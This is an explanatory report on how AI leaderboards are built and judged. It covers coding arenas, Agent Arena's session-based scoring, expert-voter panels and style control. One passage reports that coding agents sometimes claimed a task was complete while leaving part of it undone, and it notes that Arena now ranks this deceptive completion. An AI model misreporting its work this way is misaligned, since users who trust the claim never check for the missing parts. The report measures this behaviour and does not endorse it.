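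When LMArena launched Code Arena, it said it would score models separately on functionality, usability and fidelity, but the public table gives each model a single score. In May 2026 Arena still listed separate results for execution success and visual quality as future work. An operator could start more simply by asking voters two questions, which application works better and which looks better, and publishing a ranking for each. It could also run automatic checks on each application and add the difference in checks passed to the Bradley–Terry fit, as style control does with length. The size of the coefficient would show how much working features affect votes.

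### Faults that no one clicks on

Voters can detect some faults only by reading the code or attacking the application. A login page that stores passwords as plain text looks the same as one that protects them, and a shop can display every product correctly while letting customers change the price. These faults mattered little when models built single pages that no one would use again, but they matter more for full-stack applications with user accounts and databases, which Arena invites visitors to deploy.

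BigCodeArena's filter excluded two-thirds of its conversations, either because no one ran the code or because the exchange ended before a second turn. The figure combines both reasons, so it doesn't show how many voters skipped testing. But it does show that operators can't assume voters will test thoroughly, even on a site built for running code.

Models also sometimes present unfinished work as complete. Arena studied agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, and found that they usually covered every part of a request. When they failed, they typically left one part unfinished. In rarer cases, the agent could have reported the missing part but claimed the work was complete. A voter who trusts that claim has no reason to check for missing parts. In October 2026, Arena began publishing a ranking of this deceptive completion, separate from the voting leaderboards.

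Collecting more votes does not expose faults that are hidden from voters, so the operator of a coding arena needs other checks. The operator can write tests for the functions that a prompt implies, scan the code for common security holes, and ask a programmer who has time to read the code of both applications to judge a sample of battles. If the programmer disagrees with many of the original votes, the leaderboard needs a separate score for the aspects of quality that voters miss.

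### Position and speed

People may favour whichever answer they see first. Arena corrects for left-hand bias in the battles it inserts into the text, vision, search and document arenas, but its changelog lists no such correction for Code Arena.

In WebDev Arena, where voters compare two running applications, the left application won 36.6% of battles and the right one 37%, a difference small enough to be chance. If the site assigned sides at random, this suggests that position had almost no overall effect on votes. Any arena that randomises sides can easily run the same check. It matters most for editor arenas, because a programmer in the middle of writing code may accept the first suggestion that looks usable.

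Speed is harder to deal with because it is partly a real advantage. In Windsurf's editor arena, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok Code Fast, which are built for speed, ranked above their larger siblings, and the company titled its report "The People Want Speed". The ranking does not prove that speed was the cause. The fast models may have been better suited to the small jobs that people do in an editor, or voters may have found both answers good enough and chosen the faster one.

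Programmers value quick answers, so an operator who wants to know which model they would rather use should let speed affect the ranking. To rank models by code quality, the operator has to remove that effect. Showing both answers only when both are ready does this, but makes everyone wait for the slower model. The operator can instead add the difference in response time to the Bradley–Terry fit. Code Arena stores the response time with each vote, so Arena could estimate the effect without collecting new data.

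### Frameworks that suit some models

An arena that runs code from many models on the same system has to specify how that code is written. WebDev Arena required models to use React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, follow a fixed project structure, and fit the whole application in one file. In *WebDev Arena*, Willison reported a test in which the prompt began "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript". Both models built React applications anyway, because the site's standing instructions required it. Willison concluded that the site was really a test of React and two related tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 196 points ahead of second place in an early table that Willison reproduced, and some of that lead may reflect its skill with those tools.

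Models also had to return their code in a fixed data format. Some could not do this reliably, and according to Epoch AI, a second model converted their code. The visitor saw the result even if it contained errors, so a bad conversion could make the original model lose a battle.

Vichare and colleagues tested the format by entering four models in the arena both with and without it.

| Model | Gain without the format, format study | Gain without the format, full leaderboard |
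|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | +16 points | −9 points |
| o3-mini | +24 points | +10 points |
| o1 | +13 points | +5 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | +89 points | +75 points |

They reported a statistically significant gain for every model, but o1's gain of 13 points is smaller than their own margin of error of about 14, and the result for o3-mini at high effort is borderline. On the article's full leaderboard, the gains for the OpenAI models shrink or reverse. Only the Gemini model's gain is large and consistent. The format rule had lowered that model's score by at least 75 points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place on today's text leaderboard.

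Code Arena relaxed the restrictions and lets models work with several files. In February 2026, Arena split the ranking in two, one for single HTML documents and one for larger React applications, so poor results in React no longer lower the rank of a model that writes good plain HTML.

The choice of tools can also favour a model. Laboratories train their models with particular commands for editing files and running programs, and those models may work less well with Arena's commands. Since March 2026 Arena has listed some OpenAI models a second time with the label "codex-harness", meaning the software around OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Readers can compare a model's two entries to see how much the surrounding software contributes. But if only some companies get such an entry, the table compares their best set-up with everyone else's default. Operators should therefore offer the option to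 every laboratory or rank those entries separately.

### Prompts that make good demonstrations

People who visit an arena to see what models can do ask for things that are fun to look at. The largest groups of requests in WebDev Arena were website design (15.3%), games (12.1%) and copies of well-known products (11.6%). Maintaining old programs takes up much of a working programmer's time, but it is poorly suited to a side-by-side demonstration.

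The site's sample prompts added to this, because many visitors clicked one on the front page. Five requests, including ones for copies of WhatsApp and the code editor VS Code, accounted for about 16,000 of the 103,096 votes. A laboratory could prepare its model for those five tasks and gain an advantage in about a sixth of the battles.

Vichare and colleagues thinned out the repeated prompts, which left 61,473 votes, and recomputed the ranking. Only a few models changed places, but the leader's advantage over GPT-4o fell from 399 to 347 points, and the spread of the top ten fell from 261 to 233. They attributed the changes in score mainly to the smaller amount of data. Less data makes scores noisier, but it shouldn't lower nearly all the leaders' scores together. It is more likely that the sample prompts on the front page separated the models better than visitors' own requests did. If so,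 about a tenth of the original spread came from those sample prompts.

Operators who want to show example prompts can rotate a large set and exclude votes on unedited examples from the ranking. The growing share of business applications suggests that the problem also eases as models become useful enough for people to bring their own work.

### Agent Arena and the end of the side-by-side vote

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, a leaderboard for agents that does not use battles. In Agent Mode, a visitor gives one agent a job, such as fixing a program or analysing a set of accounts, and works with it until the job is done. Agent Arena ranks models using records of these sessions.

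Each session draws its main model at random. Visitors therefore cannot give the hard jobs to one model and the easy ones to another, and over many sessions every model gets a similar mix of tasks and people. A model's score is its effect on the outcome:

effect of model m = average outcome if m handled every session − average outcome if all models were equally likely

Suppose three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks. If each were drawn equally often, the average would be 50%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If the site instead gives half of all sessions to the weakest model and a quarter to each of the others, the unweighted average falls to 47.5%. Arena corrects for this by giving more weight to sessions with models it draws less often. It also gives more weight to recent sessions.

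The same method can estimate the effect of any part of an agent. If the site also chose the instructions or the set of tools at random, it could estimate each part's effect separately from the model's. At launch, Arena varied only the main model. It measured outcomes with five signals, which it analysed one by one and then averaged.

| Signal at launch | What counted in a model's favour |
|---|---|
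| Confirmed success | The user's last click on a task was "approve" |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages held more praise than complaint |
| Steerability | The user accepted the agent's fix after a correction |
| Bash recovery | The agent quickly got past an error on the command line |
| Tool hallucination | The agent did not call a tool that doesn't exist |

In the launch ranking, which Arena reproduced, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at high effort came first with an effect of +10.7%, Gemini 3.5 Flash came tenth with +0.4%, and Grok 4.3 came last with −25.1%.

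Two of the signals turned out to favor models that made mistakes. Steerability counted only turns that followed a correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that got the job right the first time got no credit. On 30 September Arena began counting every turn it could judge. Bash recovery had the same flaw, and its fixed rules also misclassified some correct tests as errors and missed some real errors. In October Arena replaced it with a count of failures per command, using an LLM judge to identify failures. Many models moved on the leaderboard as a result. Designers of such signals can catch this flaw in advance by working out what score a perfect session would get.

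By 22 November 2026, Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), the programming part of Agent Arena, drew on 1,064,228 sessions with 69 models. It now combines task completion, praise and complaint, steerability, and reliability on the command line. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 1,487, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,380, and the tenth-placed model had 1,263. These scores don't come from battles, so the 224-point spread between first and tenth place can't be converted into a win rate with the arena-score formula or compared with Code Arena's spread of 172.

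The choice of signals makes a large difference at the top of the ranking. On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 1,346, Fable 5.2 had 1,338 and Opus 5.5 had 1,334, so a reader who cares only about finished work can treat the three as close rivals. Fable's 107-point lead on the index comes from the other three signals.

### Why long tasks don't suit battles

Battles on coding agents' work would be hard to collect because each vote would require so much checking. According to Arena's usage figures, Agent Mode handled 160,480 tasks in one week and wrote about 1,000 lines of code per coding session. To compare two agents, a voter would have to check about 2,000 lines, or test both applications thoroughly enough to find what the agents had left out.

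The voter would also have to wait for the slower model to finish, and Fable 5.2's median coding task takes an hour. That task costs $33 and Opus 5.5's costs about $9, so a battle between them would cost about $42. At that price, the 690 decisive votes needed for an even chance of settling a 26-point lead would cost about $29,000.

Many real jobs also can't be done twice for comparison. Since August 2026, Arena's agents have been able to change a visitor's own code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and since October they have been able to act through services such as Gmail. A user can't have two agents each email a customer and then pick the better email.

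Single sessions give up a statistical advantage of battles, in which both models get the same prompt and neither faces a harder task. In Agent Arena, one model may get a hard task and another an easy one, and only a large number of sessions evens this out. If two models each complete around 60% of their tasks, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 750 sessions per model, and detecting a difference of 1 point takes more than 18,000. The Coding Index averages about 15,000 sessions per model, enough to detect differences of little more than 1 point if every session yields a usable outcome.

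Sessions often end without an outcome, because some users never press "approve" or "disapprove" and a frustrated one may leave. Randomisation makes the groups of users comparable at the start, but it doesn't make the users who respond comparable. If a bad model's unhappiest users leave before they complain, its remaining sessions make it look better than it is. An operator should publish the share of sessions with no outcome for each model, and be suspicious of a ranking in which those shares differ widely.

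The method also still needs a competent judge. Approval, praise and accepted corrections all come from the same person who would have voted, and that person can miss a security hole when reviewing one application as easily as when comparing two. The command-line signal doesn't depend on the user, but it measures how smoothly an agent works, not whether the result is right.

Arena has kept battles for results that people can compare at a glance. It still ranks models on web development by votes, and since October 2026 Agent Mode has sometimes offered visitors two images to choose between. Those choices count towards the image leaderboard.

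## Recruiting voters with proven expertise

Voters who can't read code can still run it to see whether it works. Nobody can test a treatment plan or a review of the scientific literature this way, so judging one takes knowledge of the field. An operator can recruit people who have that knowledge, check their qualifications and count only their votes.

Several groups have tried versions of this. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had researchers compare answers based on scientific papers. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians compare answers to medical questions. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare answers and score each one. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) had professionals compare models' work with work by people in the same occupation. *How Profession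 Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorted the voters on Scale AI's Showdown by profession.

| Project | Voters | Votes | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena, to January 2026 | 102 researchers, plus the public | 20,832 | 47 |
| MedArena, March to November 2025 | 357 clinicians | 1,571 | 12 |
| MOOVE, August 2026 | at least 736 clinicians | 26,804 | 13 |
| GDPval, 2025 | professionals in 44 occupations | about 13,900 | 7 |
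| Showdown, to November 2025 | users in 12 professional groups | 108,176 | not given |

Arena has its own expert project. LMArena's *Introducing BiomedArena* announced a partnership with the company DataTecnica to rank models for biomedical research, and said scientists at the US National Institutes of Health were already using the site. The announcement doesn't report the number of experts, the number of votes or any measure of agreement, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the rankings are. *BioMedArena* (2026) is a different project, an automated testing toolkit with no human voters.

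### Which qualification to require, and how to check it

SciArena's 102 researchers each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and took an hour of training. The publication requirement admits people early in their careers, and all 42 of the engineers were PhD or other graduate students. OpenAI required much more: at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14), a strong résumé, a video interview, a background check and a quiz.

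A voter's qualification should show that they have done the kind of work they will judge, so a stricter standard isn't always better. A doctoral student who reads new papers every week may judge a literature review better than a professor who no longer does. Judging a contract calls for someone who has negotiated a few.

Checks also differ in what they prove. MedArena accepts either an account with Doximity, a professional network that confirms its members are licensed US clinicians, or a National Provider Identifier, the number that US healthcare providers use for billing. These numbers are public, so a valid one doesn't prove that the voter is the clinician it belongs to. MedArena also requires credentials from clinicians outside the United States but doesn't verify them, so not all of its 357 voters are verified experts.

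On Showdown, a language model assigns the job title from each voter's résumé to one of 12 groups. This is practical for 100,000 battles, but the groups are broad, and a résumé may be out of date. Scale AI used a stricter method earlier. Verified specialists assessed the models on its first leaderboards, according to *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024).

A leaderboard can also mix experts with everyone else. SciArena is open to the public, and its ranking counts public votes that pass a filter for odd voting patterns, whatever the voter's qualifications. Three SciArena researchers reviewed 150 public votes. They could judge 133 of them, and called 9% of those wrong and another 17% debatable. That is a decent result, but an operator who advertises expert judgment should publish a separate ranking based only on votes from verified voters.

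### Own questions or assigned tasks

On SciArena, MedArena and Showdown, experts vote on answers to their own questions, which brings in harder and more realistic prompts. Gu and colleagues rated 61% of the medical questions from healthcare professionals and 51% of the legal questions from legal professionals as highly difficult. Only about a third of MedArena's questions asked for the kind of factual recall that medical exams test. Most of the rest concerned treatment, diagnosis, paperwork or how to explain something to a patient.

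Few questions on a general site come from professionals in the relevant field. In Scale's chat application, they wrote only 11% of the health questions and 3.7% of the legal questions. Keeping only 3.7% of the votes would make the confidence intervals more than five times as wide, so an operator who wants a ranking based on lawyers' votes has to recruit lawyers.

People also tend to ask about things they don't know. One MedArena user asked how the 2021 guidelines for diagnosing CIDP, a nerve disorder, differ from the 2010 ones. A neurologist is well placed to look up the answer, but when voting may be no more likely than the models to have it right.

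Assigned tasks avoid this problem, because the operator can choose graders who already know the material. They also let several experts judge the same pair of answers. Kocaman used this design in CLEVER. Practising doctors, who didn't know which model wrote which answer, compared GPT-4o with two medical models on summarising clinical text, extracting information from it and answering research questions. The drawback is that the tasks take a lot of work to make. An average GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours to complete, and each one went through about five human reviews. A fixed set of tasks also becomes outdated.

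The operator also has to assign models to tasks at random. In MOOVE, experts in different specialities chose which models to test, and models that can read images got more of the hard image cases. Both models in each battle still answered the same question, but the models' overall error rates are not comparable because they faced different mixes of cases.

### How long experts take, and whether they explain their votes

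Wu and colleagues report that MedArena's clinicians took a median of 55 seconds per vote and an average of 2.5 minutes. They present this as careful work compared with the few seconds they say ordinary arena users spend. But a typical pair of answers totaled about 8,200 characters, or some 1,300 words, which takes more than five minutes to read in full. Only about a tenth of the votes took that long. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, and an expert can skim to the decisive sentence, but the clinicians can't have checked the details for most votes.

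Time is also what makes expert votes expensive. OpenAI's graders took an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged a task, which cost $86 at the median wages for their occupations, or about $47 an hour. At that rate, 4,000 votes would cost:

| Time per vote | Example | Cost of 4,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | median vote on MedArena | $2,900 |
| 4 minutes | graduate students checking facts for Chatbot Arena | $12,600 |
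| 109 minutes | first grading of a GDPval task | $344,000 |

These figures exclude recruitment costs, and specialist doctors and senior lawyers earn far more than $47 an hour. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum time long enough to read both answers, and to pay for longer checks on a sample.

LLM judges would be cheaper, but they were poor substitutes in both projects that tested them. SciArena's best judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human voter in 65% of battles that didn't end in a tie. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with its experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves, but it did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models. Both tests used models from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

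Asking voters for reasons helps an operator find out what the votes measure. On MedArena, reasons were optional, and clinicians gave one for only 153 votes, or 9.7%. About a third of those reasons praised depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy, but voters who give reasons may not be typical. OpenAI required detailed justifications, which showed that Claude, Grok and Gemini most often lost to the human professionals because they didn't follow instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting. A rubric like MOOVE's, which asks clinicians to score each answer for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities, takes less effort than a written justification and is easier to analyse.

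### How many experts should judge each pair

When the goal is a ranking, asking several experts about each battle and taking a majority vote is usually a waste of their time, even though experts often disagree.

Suppose each battle has one answer that most experts would prefer, and each expert picks it with probability q. Two experts then agree with probability

a = q² + (1 − q)²

Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a similar field judge 400 battles. The two researchers agreed in 82% of cases, which implies that q is 90%. The 71% agreement among OpenAI's graders implies that q is about 82%. These estimates are simplifications, because both projects allowed ties, and OpenAI's figure gives half credit when only one grader calls a tie.

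If each expert picks the preferred answer 82% of the time (q = 82%), a majority of three picks it 91% of the time. This reduces the number of battles needed to settle a gap by about 40%, but each battle takes three votes, so the total number of votes rises by about 80%. Having the three experts judge different battles would therefore settle the gap with fewer votes.

A second opinion on a sample is still worth having, because it is the only way to measure agreement between judges. Using several judges per task also makes sense when tasks are expensive. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt 220 tasks three times and had three experts grade each attempt. That makes nine comparisons per task for each model, or 13,860 across all seven models.

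### Which gaps a few thousand votes can settle

An expert arena rarely gets more than a few thousand votes a year. Suppose one collects 4,000 decisive votes on twenty models. Each battle involves two models, so each model takes part in 400 battles. For closely matched models, the 95% interval on a score after n battles is about ±680/√n points, or ±34 points after 400. The interval on the difference between two scores is √2 times as wide, or ±48 points.

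| Votes on twenty models | Battles per model | Interval on each score | Gap with an even chance of being settled | Gap with a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 200 | ±48 | 68 points | 113 points |
| 4,000 | 400 | ±34 | 48 points | 80 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | ±22 | 30 points | 50 points |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | ±15 | 22 points | 36 points |

With 4,000 votes, the arena can separate strong models from mediocre ones, but it probably can't separate even first place from tenth if they are only 26 points apart, as on Arena's text leaderboard. Expert votes solve this only if experts see larger differences between the models.

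The operator can learn more from the same number of votes by dropping weak models early. If all 4,000 votes went to the five strongest models, each would take part in 1,600 battles, and a 24-point gap would have an even chance of being settled. SciArena did close to the opposite. In its January 2026 table, last-placed Llama 4 Scout has the most battles of any model, at 2,112, while GPT-5.1, one of the newest, has 200.

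The leaderboards that have published scores look as follows.

| Project | First to second place | First to tenth place | Separated pairs in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciArena | 25 points | 110 points | about 12 of 45 |
| MedArena | 25 points | 336 points | 24 of 45 |
| MOOVE | about 16 points | about 190 points | 28 of 45 |

SciArena's count of separated pairs uses intervals estimated from the number of battles, and MOOVE's gaps were converted from a different scale. None of the three leaderboards shows which model is best, because the top two models' intervals overlap in each.

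MedArena separates twice as many pairs as SciArena with a thirteenth of the votes. This doesn't mean that clinicians are better judges, because MedArena ranked only ten models, so its top ten runs from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in first place to the much weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash in last. It left two models out of the table because they had too few votes. One was apparently Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the paper's summary lists among the top three.

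SciArena's top ten is a fairer test because it is drawn from 47 models. Its spread of 110 points is about four times that of Arena's text leaderboard. But its models were released up to seven months apart, and some of the spread is random error, because half of the ten have fewer than 360 battles. None of the three tables includes a model from Arena's top ten of November 2026, so it is still unknown how far apart experts would rate today's leaders.

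GDPval compares models with human professionals, not directly with each other. In its cost analysis, GPT-5 beat the human professional in 39.0% of comparisons, o3 in 35.2% and GPT-4o in 12.5%. When converted to points, these rates put GPT-5 about 28 points ahead of o3 and 260 ahead of GPT-4o.

### Whether the crowd already agrees with experts

Recruiting experts would be pointless if ordinary voters chose the same winners. Chiang and colleagues nearly concluded that they do in 2024, when the graduate students serving as experts agreed with 73% to 83% of the crowd's votes.

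But all 160 battles in that test pitted GPT-4 Turbo against a much weaker model, either Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts nearly always preferred GPT-4 Turbo, so high agreement was easy to reach. The table compares the crowd with an imaginary voter who always picks GPT-4 Turbo's answer without reading either one.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Expert | Crowd's agreement with the expert | Imaginary voter's agreement |
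|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | first | 73% | 89% |
| Llama-2-13b | second | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | first | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | second | 83% | 89% |

With ties excluded, the imaginary voter agrees with the experts more often than the crowd does in every row, so the crowd's level of agreement is weak evidence that voters can judge answers. That level also doesn't carry over to models of similar quality, where always picking the same model would match the experts only about half the time. A useful repeat of the study would use battles between two of today's leading models.

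Still, a crowd can produce the right ranking without judging each battle well, as long as its mistakes are random. Suppose experts recognise the better answer with probability q and ordinary voters with probability c. For closely matched models, one expert vote is then worth

((2q − 1) / (2c − 1))²

ordinary votes. If experts are right 90% of the time and ordinary voters 75%, that comes to 2.6 votes. If ordinary voters are right only 60% of the time, it comes to 16. Arena collects millions of votes without paying for them, so even at 16 to 1 the crowd is cheaper. Random mistakes alone seldom justify an expert panel on a large site.

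Expert voters become necessary when ordinary voters' mistakes are biased in one direction. If a certain kind of wrong answer persuades so many ordinary voters that only 45% choose the better answer, the weaker model will rank higher no matter how many votes the site collects.

SciArena offers the best evidence that this happens. Zhao and colleagues measured how citations affected votes and compared the result with that from Search Arena, where the general public votes on answers drawn from web searches. A positive number means that voters favoured answers with more citations of that kind.

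| | Citations that support the claim | Irrelevant citations |
|---|---|---|
| Search Arena, general public | +0.29 | +0.27 |
| SciArena | +0.16 | −0.15 |

The public rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as good ones, while the researchers who vote on SciArena penalized them. The questions on the two sites differ, SciArena counts contradictory citations as irrelevant, and it used o4-mini to decide which citations supported a claim. But these differences are unlikely to explain why the effect reversed. A model that pads its answers with irrelevant citations would therefore rank higher in a public vote than in a vote by researchers.

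### Where experts rank models differently

Showdown has the largest comparison of voters by profession. Gu and colleagues compared two models of the votes, one that ignored profession and one that let each profession have its own preferences. The second model fitted better by 393 on a standard scale, compared with about 209 expected from chance alone. The improvement was still 305 when they also accounted for the prompt's topic. Profession therefore affects votes even among people who ask about the same broad subject.

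But the effect is small. Averaged over 108,176 battles, the improvement beyond chance corresponds to a shift of about 2 percentage points in the typical chance of winning. That equals 14 points in arena score, or about 10 after accounting for topic. A shift of this size could still reorder leading models that are a few points apart. The test also seems to treat every vote as independent, so a few prolific voters with unusual tastes could make their profession look more distinctive than it is.

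The differences are larger for some models. In 32,535 battles about coding, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 entries much higher than other users did. Arena's Expert category, which selects prompts rather than voters, also favoured a Claude 4.5 model. Engineers also ask different questions. They made up a larger share of the users asking about servers and security, and a smaller share of those asking about spreadsheets. Their ranking may therefore differ because of what they ask rather than how they judge. To separate these effects, Scale could have engineers rejudge a few hundred battles that other users started.

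GPT-5 is another example. In November 2025, Scale AI reported that Showdown's users consistently ranked it well below other models, yet it was third on SciArena two months later. An older model, o3, led SciArena, 65 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which was then among the leaders on Arena. SciArena gives the two models in each comparison the same 30 extracts from papers and removes headings and bold type from their answers, so its voters have a different task as well as different knowledge.

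Experts don't always favour models that reason at length, either. MedArena's clinicians put GPT-4o 122 points above o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar pattern in everyday chat, where models that think for longer don't consistently win. An operator can't assume that expert voters will favour the same qualities that help models on difficult prompts.

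### What experts vote for

A qualified voter may still pick an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. MOOVE lets researchers check this because the same clinician chooses an answer and scores each one. Elhassan and colleagues compared the choices with the scores in 5,168 battles.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Chosen answer scored the same | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
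| Accuracy | 2% | 37% | 61% |
| Harmlessness | 4% | 42% | 54% |

The researchers conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety, since 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the criterion, went to an answer that was no safer or more accurate than the other. The table supports a milder reading, because clinicians very rarely chose an answer they considered less accurate or more harmful. In most of the other votes in that 39% to 46%, the clinician scored both answers the same and had to choose on other grounds.

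The researchers also found that length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They call the first group surface features, but this label may make the votes look more superficial than they are, because completeness often makes an answer more useful to a doctor.

A more serious problem is that a preference ranking doesn't show how often a model fails. Clinicians liked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B best, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings marked a clinically meaningful failure, compared with 7.2% for second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models weren't rated on the same cases, so the figures don't prove that one is more dangerous, but they show why a medical leaderboard should publish failure rates next to the ranking.

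Presentation affects experts too. On MedArena, answers with more bold text did better, although answers with more lists did worse. In GDPval, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the task called for plain text, but 46% for PDF files and 48% for PowerPoint slides. Experts may have been rewarding attractive layouts, but plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, and a good layout is part of the job when a client asks for slides.

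### Small panels and narrow specialities

A few prolific experts can dominate a small panel. Suppose ten experts cast the 4,000 votes on twenty models, so that each judges every model about 40 times. If one expert dislikes a model's tone, that affects all 40 of their votes on it. Even a weak correlation of 0.05 among an expert's votes on the same model reduces the effective number of votes by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or about 3, and makes the true intervals 1.7 times as wide. With 200 experts, each would judge a model only twice, and the effect would almost vanish.

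The usual confidence intervals don't account for this because they treat votes as independent. An operator can correct them by randomly resampling experts, each with all their votes, instead of individual votes. Recruiting more experts who each vote less also helps, although the operator must check each new expert's qualifications. MedArena's votes come from many clinicians, who averaged four or five each, but most gave only a few while a small group gave many.

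Experts can also belong to different schools of thought. A surgeon and a physiotherapist may disagree about whether a torn knee ligament needs an operation, and both may have evidence for their view. SciArena's data suggest that such differences matter more than carelessness. When researchers rejudged their own battles after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time, but two researchers agreed only 82% of the time. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, the two figures would be about equal. Some researchers may have remembered their first vote, though, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

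Agreement also depended on the field, at 87% in healthcare and 78% in the humanities and social sciences. Where schools of thought differ, an overall ranking depends on how many members of each the operator happened to recruit. *HUMAINE*, a survey of the general public, dealt with a similar problem by recruiting more than 20,000 people across 22 demographic groups. An expert arena could set quotas for countries, specialities and types of workplace, or at least publish how many votes came from each.

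Even a large panel of experts provides little data on each speciality. MedArena names Gemini 2.5 Pro as the best model for neurology because it won 8 of 13 comparisons, but a model no better than its rivals could easily do that by chance. GDPval's public set has five tasks per occupation, so a model that happens to suit two of them can look much better at that job than it is.

Experts may also vote outside their speciality. An arena that checks only for a medical licence would let a dermatologist vote on a question about epilepsy drugs. SciArena's reviewers could not judge 17 of the 150 public votes because they didn't know the subject. An arena should therefore offer a "can't judge" button and keep those responses out of the ranking. Without the button, voters who can't judge would guess or choose a tie.

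### Fatigue, payment and recognisable models

None of these projects reports whether experts vote less carefully as a session goes on. The risk of fatigue is greatest for work like GDPval's, where a single comparison can take most of a morning and may involve dozens of files. An operator can measure fatigue by repeating a few battles from the start of a session at the end, with the order of the answers swapped, and checking how often the expert picks the same answer.

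Payment affects who takes part and how they vote. Showdown doesn't pay its users, but it gives them free access to leading models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month, as one of Scale's product managers told Bloomberg. This attracts people who already use AI a lot. They can skip any vote, so the data may lack battles in which neither answer stands out. OpenAI paid its experts. Payment brings in busy professionals who would never volunteer, but paying per vote rewards speed. Paying by the hour removes that incentive, if the operator also checks quality.

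The company that pays the experts may also have models in the ranking, as OpenAI did. But its graders put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 first, which makes a strong bias towards the sponsor unlikely. Hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent such bias, because the answers can reveal which model wrote them. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models often used long dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts who use these models every day may recognise them faster than the public.

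### When experts can no longer see the difference

Experts can distinguish two models only when they can find something wrong with one or something better in the other, and in some fields few such differences remain. Elhassan and colleagues counted how often clinicians gave an answer a failing score for accuracy or harmlessness.

| Speciality | Answers judged | Share with a failing score |
|---|---|---|
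| Reading heart traces (ECGs) | 1,226 | 89.9% |
| Pathology | 1,360 | 38.2% |
| Reproductive health | 2,084 | 3.6% |
| Endocrinology | 218 | 0.5% |

When almost every answer about hormones is acceptable, endocrinologists have to choose by clarity and detail, which a patient might judge just as well. The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models probably give acceptable answers almost every time in more specialities. Expert panels are more useful in fields where models often fail. *BiomedBench Suite* covers one such field, where the most accurate model reached a response quality of only 51% on the biomedical questions behind BiomedArena.

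Failures can also become too subtle for experts to agree on. OpenAI's graders agreed most often about weaker models. Under the model above, the number of votes needed to detect a gap between two models is proportional to 1/(2a − 1), where a is the agreement between two experts. If agreement falls from 82% to 71%, a leaderboard needs 1.5 times as many votes, and if it falls to 60%, more than three times as many.

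Longer tasks are one way to restore the differences. In GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and steadily worse as tasks got longer. But longer work takes longer to check. GDPval's human baseline could also stop distinguishing the best models, since professionals already rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a colleague's in 47.6% of comparisons in 2025. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models.

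An operator can also have experts ask questions whose answers they already have but the models don't. A pathologist can submit a slide from an old case whose diagnosis later tests confirmed, and a chemist can ask about an experiment they have run but not yet published. The expert can then recognise a convincing mistake without hours of checking. Experts have a limited number of such questions, and each loses its value once the answer becomes public.

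## Checking the new ratings for style, factual errors and gaming

A category can widen the gaps between the top models and still rank them less accurately, if its voters reward length or believe false claims, or if companies have tuned their models to the site. An operator can look for these problems by refitting the scores with and without style control, checking the facts in the answers, finding out which companies could practise on the site, and comparing the ranking with capability measures that don't depend on votes.

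### Fitting the scores with and without style control

The operator fits the category's battles twice, once with the plain Bradley–Terry model and once with extra terms for length and formatting, and sees which AI models change rank. The second fit should estimate the style terms from the category's own battles because style affects votes more in some tasks than in others, as Arena found with web search. Style probably matters most where voters can't check the answers and have little else to judge by.

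Suppose model A writes longer answers than model B, and the extra length adds 10 points to A's lead across all prompts and 30 points on expert prompts.

| Prompts | A's lead without style control | Part due to length | A's lead with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| Expert | 40 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Without style control, the expert filter seems to widen the gap by 25 points, but 20 of those points come from length. If the operator applied the full leaderboard's 10-point correction to expert prompts, A's lead on them would come out at 30 points instead of 10.

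When LMSYS introduced style control in August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to a tie for first place on hard prompts. On the full leaderboard, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, dropped below most of the leading models, so presentation had accounted for part of their earlier success. Length and formatting are less likely to explain the 105-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 on expert prompts, because LMArena had already applied style control to both scores.

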